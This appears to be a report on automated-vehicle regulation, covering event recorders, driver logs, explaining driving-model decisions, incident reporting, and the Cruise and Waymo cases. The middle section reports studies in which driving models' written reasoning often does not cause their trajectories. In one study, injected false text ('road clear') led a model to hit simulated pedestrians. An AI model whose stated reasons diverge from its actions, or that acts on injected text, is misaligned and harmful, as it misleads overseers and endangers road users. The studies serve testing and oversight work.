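A heavy lorry may barely slow when it hits a car, just as a car may barely slow when it hits a pedestrian. A 40-tonne lorry that hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h loses less than 2 km/h in the impact. The EDR rule for heavy vehicles, UN Regulation 169, therefore uses other triggers, including the vehicle's last stop, the activation of a safety system and sudden deceleration. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) calls all three unreliable signs of a crash. A lorry also stops at every delivery, and its driver may brake hard for a traffic light. The paper argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive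 a trigger for storing time-series data over several months. It proposes using the airbag system, where a lorry has one, or a new independent trigger alongside detected collisions. OICA and CLEPA are industry bodies with an interest in recording less, but their technical point is sound.

The dispute over near misses is harder to settle. If the pedestrian in the sample had jumped clear, a recorder triggered only by collisions would have saved no data, although the taxi had made the same mistake. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed a trigger in November 2025 based on time to collision, the measure used in Regulation 157's cut-in rule. The recorder would save its data whenever this time fell below a set limit.

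The limit is hard to set. A car that approaches a queue at 30 km/h and has 10 metres left to stop in is 1.2 seconds from a collision, but it needs only firm, ordinary braking. A limit of 1.5 seconds would fill the memory with such stops and store many more pictures of passers-by. A limit of half a second would miss many frightening encounters. The calculation also depends on what the system perceives. Uber's software did not place Herzberg fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and a system cannot calculate a time to collision with a cyclist it never detects. The trigger would still catch the taxi that brakes for a shadow under a bridge, because the software would calculate a time to collision with the pedestrian it wrongly detected.

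The expert group postponed near misses to a second phase of work. In March 2026 it decided that the concept and its contribution to safety first needed clarifying. OICA and CLEPA's June proposals contain a narrower version of the idea, in which emergency braking triggers the EDR to record values including the time to collision, from 0 to 5 seconds. This would capture near misses in which emergency braking activated, but not those in which the car kept going and a pedestrian jumped out of the way.

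### Storage, access and privacy

A recorder has to survive the crash it records. For heavy vehicles, UNECE's *UN R169* (2026) lets manufacturers either meet requirements on mounting position and shock resistance or demonstrate that the recorder survives an impact of specified severity. The expert group agreed on wording for power and communication failures in the DSSAD, but as of February it had not decided whether storage should resist fire. This is a serious gap for electric vehicles, whose batteries can burn for hours.

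Draft guidance for the UN rules allows data storage on or off the vehicle. Either way, investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a vehicle has manual controls, its display must also show data on ADS activation and deactivation, but data-protection rules may restrict access to the time stamps. An activation entry without a time does little to help a driver prove that the ADS was driving at 17:42, so the standard interface matters more than the display.

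The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft global text gave access to "authorized entities" without defining them or specifying what legal process they must follow. It also objected to showing location data on the infotainment screen. Both objections are reasonable. A list of times and places can reveal where someone lives or receives medical treatment, and the next person to hire the car should not be able to read it.

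But if access is too restricted, only the manufacturer may be able to read the evidence. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019 involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, Tesla said it could not find key crash data. A specialist working for the victims' side later recovered the data from the car's computer. Keeping a copy that outsiders can read without the company's help reduces this risk.

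To protect against tampering, a recorder can sign each record with a secret key, so that changing an entry later invalidates its signature. If the recorder also numbers the records, a deleted one leaves a gap in the sequence. But a signature cannot show that the sensor was working or that the software classified an object correctly.

National law partly determines how long the data are kept. Germany's Road Traffic Act, for instance, requires data on changes of control to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the vehicle was in an accident. The longer period gives an injured person time to bring a claim, but six months may be too short for an investigator looking for a pattern in minor incidents.

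### The United States and China

American federal law does not require manufacturers to install an EDR, but if they fit one in a light vehicle, a regulation known as Part 563 specifies what it must record. Part 563 traditionally required data from the five seconds before a crash, at two samples a second. In December 2024 NHTSA issued a rule to increase this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. No federal standard requires DSSAD. SAE International's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs)* lists 39 data elements to show what the ADS "saw" and "did", but it is voluntary.

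California's vehicle code fills part of the gap by requiring automated vehicles to store sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that nobody can overwrite, and to preserve it for three years. Thirty seconds is more than four times the UN's period for images before the trigger. But the code does not list the individual data elements, so two companies can comply with records that are hard to compare.

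A 2015 federal law makes EDR data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. Other people generally need consent or a court order to get the data, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations. The law protects private motorists, but a robotaxi's owner is usually a company, so a pedestrian injured by the taxi may have to sue before seeing the record.

China and the EU require crash recorders in new passenger cars, while the United States leaves installation to the manufacturer. China also has a separate mandatory standard for the automated-driving recorder, GB 44497-2024, which covers recording, storage, retrieval, information security and crash resistance. It took effect in January 2026, a year before Regulation 185 is likely to enter into force.

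### Logs for lorries without drivers

Lorries carry another record, meant to stop tired people from driving. In the United States, a goods lorry driver may drive at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty. An electronic logging device connected to the engine records the time, location, engine hours and distance. The driver logs in, marks periods of work and rest, and certifies the record each day. European lorries use a tachograph, into which each driver inserts a personal card.

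These devices are designed on the assumption that a moving lorry has a human driver. If an American lorry moves while nobody is logged in, the device records "unidentified driving", and the haulage company must assign the trip to a driver or explain it. A device left running in a driverless lorry would therefore record many trips as unidentified driving. European tachographs likewise record driving without a valid card as an irregular event.

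The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates American haulage, asked in 2019 how its rules should apply to self-driving lorries. In 2023 it asked more about remote assistants, the people who advise a vehicle from a distance. Unlike software, remote assistants get tired, so there is a good case for logging their hours and the vehicles they helped.

Driving time is more awkward to record in mixed operation, when a person sits in the driver's seat while the ADS drives. American rules define driving time as all time at the controls of a commercial vehicle in operation, which, read literally, includes this person's time. In May 2025, for example, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat of its driverless lorries at the request of the truck manufacturer Paccar. Counting the observer's hours makes sense if they may have to take over. If they never drive, the limit on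 driving time shortens the lorry's working day without preventing a tired person from driving it.

Many companies plan to use human drivers between depots and motorway terminals, and the ADS between terminals. The driver's log would then cover only the local stretches, and the DSSAD's activation times could show when each one ended. A roadside inspector would need both records. Inspectors currently ask the driver to transfer the log, so a driverless lorry needs another way to send its log. The log should also name the software version and the person who last inspected the brakes, since no driver is there to answer for either.

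## Explaining why the vehicle did it

A recorder can show that a taxi braked for a pedestrian who was not there, but usually not why the software registered one. Several people may need that explanation.

The engineer needs to know the cause in enough detail to change the software and check that the change worked. The approval authority needs to know whether the system drives well for reasons that will still hold on streets where it has not been tested. A crash investigator wants to reconstruct one event and find out whether other vehicles could repeat it. A passenger mostly wants to know whether something is wrong, and an injured person needs evidence of who was at fault.

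### What the law gives each of them

Vehicle law mostly requires manufacturers to document the system and seldom requires anyone to explain a single decision. The UN rules require a safety case and a safety management system, which give the authority a general account of the system. Reports on particular occurrences come closest to explaining one decision, but the manufacturer sends them to the authority, not to the people in the crash.

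Engineers can inspect their own company's software without needing a legal right to do so, but their access to a supplier's model depends on the contract. Investigators have stronger powers. The American NTSB can subpoena records, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. But a company can only hand over the information it has, and it may not know why its model braked.

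Passengers get the least explanation of what a vehicle did. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a narrow duty to explain in September 2026. A system that breaks off a handover to the driver would have to tell the user promptly and give the reason. The EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for listed high-risk uses, which include some work-allocation software but not driving. EU data-protection law entitles people to information about the logic of some fully automated decisions based on their personal data, but this suits a refused loan much better than a braking command.

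The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help injured people obtain evidence and prove a defect. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer therefore bears some of the risk that nobody can explain its system. In the United States, an injured person generally has to sue and seek the documents through the court.

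### Reading the software's intermediate outputs

If a modular system's object list contains the false pedestrian under the bridge, that entry appears to explain the taxi's hard stop. The engineer can check this by deleting the pedestrian from the list and running the planner again. If the taxi now drives on, the entry caused the braking. This test doesn't explain why the perception network falsely detected a pedestrian.

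End-to-end systems vary more than their name suggests. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many keep structured intermediate results and train them together to improve the final plan. UniAD, for example, still detects and tracks objects, maps the road and predicts movement. At the other extreme, PilotNet went straight from camera images to steering.

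Displaying UniAD's detected objects on a screen does not by itself show that the planner used them. The planner may work from richer internal signals, which the boxes on the screen simplify. The deletion test matters more here than in modular software, because an engineer might remove the pedestrian's box and find that the taxi brakes anyway.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map colours the camera image according to how much each part influenced an output, such as the braking command. The simplest kind uses gradients. If b(x) is the braking command for image x, the score of pixel i is the size of ∂b/∂xᵢ, which measures how much braking would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

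This can fail when the model is already certain, because a small change to any one pixel then makes almost no difference. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a reference image x′, often plain black, and blending in the real image step by step. The score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂b(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 (the reference image) to 1 (the real one). The scores of all the pixels add up to the difference in braking between the two images, so the map accounts for the whole of it. But the choice of reference matters. A black shadow on a black reference gives xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so the shadow under the bridge would score nothing even if it caused the braking.

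An engineer can check a map by covering its highest-scoring region and seeing whether the braking changes more than it does when they cover a random region of the same size. In a similar test of PilotNet in 2017, Nvidia's engineers shifted the highlighted regions sideways, and the steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Another check is to scramble the model's learned weights, which should change the map completely. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), some popular methods produced nearly the same map, so those maps could not have been showing what the model had learned.

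Even a map that passes both checks shows only which parts of the image influenced the model. A bright patch under the bridge doesn't show whether the model took the shadow for a pedestrian or a pothole.

### Replaying the scene with one thing changed

The earlier test of the braking taxi, which ran the recording again without the shadow, was a counterfactual replay. Each run should change only one thing. Suppose the taxi approaches the bridge at 50 km/h with a cyclist on the pavement. The figures are illustrative, and full braking means 6 m/s².

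| Change to the recording | Planned speed after two seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 7 km/h |
| Cyclist removed | 7 km/h |
| Shadow removed | 50 km/h |
| A similar patch of plain road repainted | 7 km/h |

The shadow, not the cyclist, caused the braking. The last row is a control, because editing an image can disturb a model no matter what the edit removes. If the taxi had also stopped braking after the engineer repainted plain road, the result for the shadow would be weak evidence that the shadow caused the braking.

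*CausalDriveBench*, by Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), classifies objects as active, dormant or distractors. An object is active if removing it throughout the previous two seconds would change how the vehicle moves. It is dormant if it has no effect now but could gain one within half a second through a single realistic movement, and a distractor if it is neither. The cyclist is dormant if they had no effect on the taxi's motion but could have entered its path with one swerve. In that case it would be wrong to say that the taxi "slowed for a cyclist", though the explanation is tempting because a dormant object looks like a good reason to slow down.

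Removing one object at a time can miss a cause. If a bridge's shadow and a drifting plastic bag would each have triggered full braking on its own, removing either one changes nothing, and the engineer has to remove both. The result also applies only to the scene tested. It identifies the trigger but not the gap in the training data that made the model sensitive to it, so the engineer has to repeat the test under other bridges.

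Realistic editing takes considerable work. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed objects from recordings for three driving models, including 157 objects for one model. They also had to remove shadows, reflections and glare, and they discarded scenes where, for example, the red glow of a removed car's tail lights remained.

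### Reasoning that the model writes itself

Vision-language-action models seem to make explanation easier because they write a reason, such as "slow down for the red traffic light", before producing a trajectory (the planned path for the next few seconds). A passenger or investigator naturally assumes that the written reason explains the path.

The reasoning that a driving model writes out may not be what determined the vehicle's trajectory. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some designs produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, without making the trajectory depend on the text. One practical reason is that writing out long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Even when a model does use its text to produce the trajectory, the text can have little effect because the model also has the camera images.

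Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish two standards for a model's explanations. Behavioural faithfulness requires the description of the scene, the stated reason and the trajectory to be consistent. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the decision to depend on the text, so that changing "keep lane" to "turn right" produces a right turn. Consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but does not prove it, because a model can choose its path some other way and write a matching reason. Testing for mechanistic faithfulness therefore requires changing the text and checking whether the trajectory changes to match.

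### Does the text match the trajectory, or cause it?

An early study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), compared models trained with and without written reasoning, camera images and text inputs such as the vehicle's own motion. According to Manalu and colleagues' summary, planning could stay strong without the reasoning or the images but got worse without the text inputs. The models had learned to rely on the car's recent motion as a shortcut, since it often predicts the next few seconds quite well. Because the experiment compared differently trained models, it could not show whether a given trained model uses its own reasoning.

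Manalu and colleagues therefore edited the reasoning of four finished models while keeping the images fixed. They reversed or negated the stated decision, substituted a sentence from another scene, deleted the text, or replaced it with meaningless filler. They measured how far each edit moved the trajectory, subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase, and compared the result with the movement caused by blanking the cameras.

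Reversing the decision in the text of Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 moved the trajectory by an average of 0.64 metres, about 19% of the 3.28 metres it moved when the cameras were blanked. No other change in meaning had a larger relative effect in any of the models. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did, and reversing ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

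In *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the models' written reasoning while the models drove in the CARLA simulator. When they inserted a passage that ORION had written while braking into a drive on an empty road, it shortened ORION's planned distance in 82% of steps. The same words in random order had almost exactly the same effect, and the word "depicts" repeated many times had nearly twice the effect, so the text influenced ORION for reasons other than its meaning.

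Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the inserted text. When the text described a stopped car that did not exist, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less than normal over six seconds.

| Model | Does its text match its trajectory? | Does changing the meaning change the trajectory? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Yes, for 187 of 202 stated directions | A little, by up to 10% of the blank-camera effect |
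| ORION | Mostly, for 74% to 100% of the distance driven | Hardly, since shuffled words work as well |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Often not, with 71 of 155 stated directions followed | Yes, by 14% to 19% of the blank-camera effect |

An assessor who only compared the text with the trajectory would trust the wrong models. In AutoVLA and ORION, the text and trajectory appear to match because the same images lead to both.

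Alpamayo 1.5's score is probably too low. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the trajectory ended on, so a small nudge to the right on a road that bends left could count as a contradiction. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) judged the same model's manoeuvres by hand in *Drive the Thoughts*. They first set aside 50 of 150 explanations as unreliable, mostly because the stated reason did not fit the scene. The trajectory matched the text in 74 of the other 100.

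The studies also differ on how strongly Alpamayo's text affects its driving. Chembu and colleagues replaced its reasoning with contradictory instructions in one real street scene, and the trajectory did not change. One scene is weak evidence against hundreds, but the results can be reconciled. Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real roads, so CARLA's artificial images differ from its training data, and the model may rely more on text when it interprets images less well. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of their effects as an upper limit.

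Their last experiment shows why engineers might not want the text to have much influence, since a model that acts on its reasoning can also act on mistakes in it. They placed an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted the false statement that the road was clear. Without this statement, Alpamayo stopped every time. With it, Alpamayo hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four, though it still stopped for a car blocking the lane.

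### Evidence in favour of written reasoning

Written reasoning can be a useful warning even when it is a poor explanation. Yu, Feng and Elbaum found that 7 of the 26 trajectories that did not match a reliable explanation were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. A monitor that flags mismatches would therefore catch many dangerous plans, but it would miss some and raise frequent false alarms.

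*Lost in Fog* (2026) offers stronger support for these explanations. It disturbed the sensor data of the earlier Alpamayo R1 in eight ways across 1,996 driving clips. The disturbances that changed the stated reasoning most often also moved the trajectory furthest, with a correlation of 0.99. But that figure compares averages for only eight kinds of disturbance, and fog can disrupt the text and the trajectory separately. The proposed alarm also compares the explanation with the one the model gave for the undisturbed clip, and a car in real fog has no undisturbed view to use for that comparison.

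*CausalDriveBench* found no such link across different models. It tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes in street scenes. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and the correlation between correct answers and trajectory error was only −0.1. This shows that an authority shouldn't take good answers about traffic as evidence of good driving, but 13 models that differ in many other ways are too few to show whether any one of them uses its reasoning when driving.

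Developers can train for better explanations. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare 200 responses from Alpamayo before and after further training, and found that trajectories often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then built a critic, a program that scores how well the scene, the reasons and the action fit together, and rewarded a model for high scores. The model's consistency was 4% higher than with the leading training method, and it responded 1.6 times as well to unusual altered scenes. The second result is more encouraging, because a model could raise its consistency score just by writing more convincing text.

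Other developers are giving up readable text. *LaST-VLA* (2026) moves the intermediate reasoning into strings of numbers inside the model, partly because written reasoning sometimes makes planning worse. With such a model, an investigator would have to go back to replaying the scene.

### What explanations do to passengers' trust

Passengers' trust is well calibrated if it rises when the vehicle is reliable and falls when it is not. Researchers cannot measure this by only asking people whether they feel safer after an explanation. In their work on safety-case patterns, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues state, without testing it, that such transparency increases passengers' sense of safety, but feeling safer would be a benefit only if the vehicle were in fact safe.

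Some experiments do find higher trust. Na Du and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a driving simulator and found that they trusted the vehicle more when it explained an action before taking it rather than after, although the timing of an explanation is not evidence of how well the car drives.

*What Did My Car Say?* (2025), by Robert Kaufman and colleagues, tested how wrong explanations affected 232 people. The simulated car drove identically each time, but people who received faulty explanations rated its driving ability lower. The lower ratings could be sensible if the system that drives also writes the explanation, because a car that misdescribes the road may also misperceive it. In a model like ORION, however, the meaning of the text has almost no effect on the driving, so passengers who judge the driving by the text could just as easily overlook bad driving because the text is fluent.

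*A Transparency Paradox?*, a simulator study of 39 people by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues, came closer to measuring calibration because it varied how well the vehicle perceived its surroundings. Specific explanations made passengers feel safer when the perception system made few errors, and more anxious when the explanations revealed its errors. Passengers with calibrated trust should react roughly this way, though an operator may not welcome it. But anxiety is useful only if passengers can act on it, such as by asking the taxi to stop. None of these experiments shows that explanations lead passengers in real driverless taxis to make better decisions.

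### Japan's paper on end-to-end driving

In its October 2026 paper to the UN working group, Japan was concerned that the decisions of end-to-end systems are hard to see into, reproduce and trace to a root cause. Reproducibility deserves the most attention because replay depends on it. Nguyen and colleagues achieved it in a laboratory by fixing the random numbers their models used and feeding each model's own text back to it. The trajectory was identical in all 24 control experiments. To replay a decision after a crash, an investigator would need the same software version, the random numbers and everything the model received, including each camera's images, the vehicle's motion and the route. A legally required recorder may keep much less, because it is meant to let people reconstruct events, not rerun a model.

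A participant in the *Study of Social Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in the AI Era*, a working group of Japan's Digital Agency, warned that indiscriminate collection produces a mass of unneeded data and may still miss what matters. For end-to-end systems, a sensible minimum would be to record whatever the developer needs to reproduce the decision.

Root-cause analysis would remain harder than with modular software. Replay can establish that a shadow triggered the braking, but the engineer can't then repair a faulty perception stage on its own. The usual remedy is to retrain the model with added examples and test it again, but retraining may cause a different fault elsewhere.

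Japan proposes that the group first identify the main issues, then discuss them and consider whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, and finally amend the text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's mandate requires its proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral, and it decides by consensus. A rule only for end-to-end systems would be hard to reconcile with technology neutrality. The group could avoid this problem by requiring every manufacturer to be able to reproduce a recorded decision, whatever its software design.

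### Approval on results alone

Many engineers would say that explanation is unnecessary if the results are good. A driving examiner can pass a learner without knowing how the learner's brain recognises a cyclist, and people's accounts of their own decisions are often wrong. On this view, an authority should count crashes and test behaviour without examining how the model works internally.

In the UN talks, a Dutch proposal of October 2026 comes closest to allowing approval without explanation, though it would rely more on a company's processes than on its crash record. The proposed AI management system would cover data, development, testing, changes and monitoring, and would avoid AI-specific test procedures.

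The argument for judging vehicles by their results is strong for several tasks. A large fleet's record can show that the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, even if no one understands the software. A track test can show whether a car meets the cut-in rule. An injured pedestrian may need to prove only that a careful driver would have stopped in time, and the recorded speeds and distances can settle that without explaining the model's reasoning.

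Driving results can confirm a repair if the fault is common. Suppose taxis brake for shadows once every 20,000 miles. By the 3/n rule used earlier for crash rates, 60,000 miles without a repeat would show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower. A hundred taxis driving 200 miles a day would cover that distance in three days. If the fault occurs once in 50 million miles, the same fleet would need 150 million miles, which would take about twenty years. Engineers who know that shadows trigger the fault can instead test thousands of shadows in a night.

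The comparison with a learner driver is also limited. Examiners can pass someone after a short drive because they know how people who pass such tests usually go on to drive. A learned model can perform perfectly on the same route and then fail at something no person would find difficult. Before launch, and again when a fleet moves to a new city, an authority has few relevant results and needs a reason to believe earlier ones will still apply. An investigator deciding whether to stop a whole fleet after one death has the same problem.

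These tasks require knowledge of causes, but the car doesn't have to explain itself in writing. An authority could pick ten recorded failures and ask the manufacturer to reproduce each one and identify its trigger by making controlled changes to the scene. A manufacturer could pass this test with a model that produces no text. If it relies on written reasoning as evidence, it should also have to show that changing the meaning of the text changes where the car goes, using the exact software version it wants approved.

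## Reporting incidents and correcting faults after launch

Some faults reach the road however well a company tests, because a fleet meets situations that nobody simulated. The company then has to notice the fault, report it to the authorities and correct it.

When a self-driving taxi brakes for a shadow under a bridge, the company may first learn of the fault from a passenger's complaint, a police report or software that searches the logs for hard stops on a clear road. Someone then classifies the event, because a stop that led to an injury carries a different reporting duty from one that did not. After the company files any report the law requires, engineers investigate by replaying the scene. While they develop a fix, the company can keep its taxis off roads with low bridges. Finally, it has to verify that the taxis no longer stop for shadows but still stop for a pedestrian standing in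 one.

### What companies must report, and how soon

In the United States, the main reporting duty comes from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It binds only the companies it names, currently 106. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads if the vehicle's driving automation system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

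| Event | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Five calendar days | Five calendar days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five calendar days | No report |
| Other crash with damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Cheaper damage, if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
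| Near miss or traffic violation without a crash | No report | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't yet verified the facts. A vehicle also counts as involved if its driving contributed to a crash between others. If a taxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide, its operator may have to report a crash that the published comparisons of crash rates leave out. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

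The earlier version of the order required a report within one day for deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving vulnerable road users, and it covered every crash of an automated vehicle, however slight. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the formal report on the fifth day. The longer deadline did no harm in that case, but a company with something to hide is the least likely to contact the agency early.

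Under the 2025 changes, crashes involving Level 2 systems also no longer have to be reported just because a vehicle was towed. Consumer Reports, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, argued that the department should strengthen the programme instead of scaling it back. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order as it stood and sought approval to collect reports for three more years. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) also mentions a plan to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which matters because the order expires in April 2028, three years after its issue.

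UN Regulation 185 makes in-service monitoring and reporting a condition of approval. The draft of its global counterpart required both periodic reports and reports on individual occurrences. It distinguished "significant" from "critical" occurrences using thresholds in an annex, which included an injury needing "medical attention" and a vehicle that had to be towed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts still had provisions in square brackets in March 2026, three months before the vote, so a manufacturer should take its deadlines from the adopted text.

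Negotiators are also still working on what counts as an occurrence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal for the accompanying guidance would replace a list of maintenance problems that a manufacturer "is expected" to report with examples of what such problems "could include". Under that wording, if a workshop fitted the wrong sensor, it might be unclear whether the manufacturer should report it to the authority.

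Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves reporting thresholds and deadlines to regulations and to the conditions of each authorisation. The Act itself makes an authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator responsible for journeys with nobody in charge on board. Ministers can require both to collect and share information, and can demand more by notice. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured. Each company must also name an individual who can be prosecuted along with it. Ministers must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a yearly report.

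### How minor an event is worth reporting

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that the UN thresholds would require reports of trivial events. For example, someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy has arguably received medical attention. A driverless car may need a tow truck after a slow bump breaks one sensor, although the same bump would hardly delay a human driver. The draft also relied on detecting ambulances, which the Alliance expects to produce false alarms. It prefers the General Order's thresholds because companies already have the staff and software to apply them.

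Transport to hospital is a clearer test than medical attention, and companies can find out about it more easily. But the General Order also has a tow-away threshold for automated vehicles, so copying it would answer only half of the objection. The burden is also smaller than the letter implies. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated vehicles, each taking two hours, or the work of about six full-time employees spread over 67 companies.

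The argument for wide reporting is that how badly a crash ends depends partly on luck. A taxi that passes parked vans too fast may scrape a mirror one day and kill someone the next. If a fault sends someone to hospital once in every 50 times it occurs, an authority that hears only of hospital cases will learn of the fault after 50 events on average. With wider reporting, it could start asking questions after the first few.

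Officials still have to read the reports, and NHTSA has concluded from several thousand of them that those about minor bumps are seldom useful. In 2025 it therefore stopped collecting many reports of another driver hitting a stationary automated car, which seems reasonable. Its refusal to collect reports of near misses is harder to defend, because the agency must then rely on complaints and the press to learn about dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision.

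### What Cruise left out

A reporting rule also depends on companies reporting incidents in full. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

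Cruise's managers knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. In meetings with officials that day, staff played or tried to play a video of the crash, sometimes over a failing internet connection, and did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant the video to show the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

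On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stopped its driverless fleet across the country and recalled the software in 950 vehicles, and its chief executive left in November. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and paid a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

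Engineers could correct the pull-over fault with a software update, but the omission did more lasting damage because officials could no longer rely on what Cruise told them. NHTSA still declined in 2026 to require independent verification of crash reports, saying that checking would delay them. It could avoid the delay by accepting each report immediately and later requesting the raw recordings for a few reports chosen at random. The public can't check the reports this way, because a company may ask NHTSA to keep the narrative part confidential.

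### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo taxi driving around such a bus (Michigan Public, 2025). According to NHTSA, the taxi stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm.

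Waymo later gave the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and this feature had caused no such trouble before. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. Under the new predictions, a taxi waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

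| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case: a taxi slows to 5 mph, then passes an extended stop arm |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation, prompted by a media report |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches every affected vehicle |
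| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to hold a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo taxi passes a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant's error |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles |

When Waymo filed the recall, every affected car had already been running the new software for more than three weeks. The filing still mattered because Waymo formally admitted a safety defect and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to judge. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that Waymo said the update had meaningfully improved performance.

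The Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes of school buses and asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused the district's request without explaining why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

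The violations continued after the fix. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus loading pupils on the other side of the road. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Two days after this incident, the district reported another pass, of a bus on a special-needs route.

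According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), most of the incidents behind the November 2026 recall query took place after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. In a recall query, NHTSA examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem, which can lead to a further recall. Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations for passing school buses since March. That is mildly encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the offence and pass it to the police.

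### Where assurance failed

The first failure came before the August release. A change to Waymo's prediction software altered what an older feature did. To catch this, engineers could have run the new software on recorded encounters with school buses and checked whether the taxi stayed still until the stop arm folded. A test that checked only whether the taxi stopped would have missed the fault, because in many of these encounters it did stop.

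Detection after launch worked better. Waymo's monitoring picked up a case from 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. The company then took 38 days to decide on a fix and another 18 to finish installing it. Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November.

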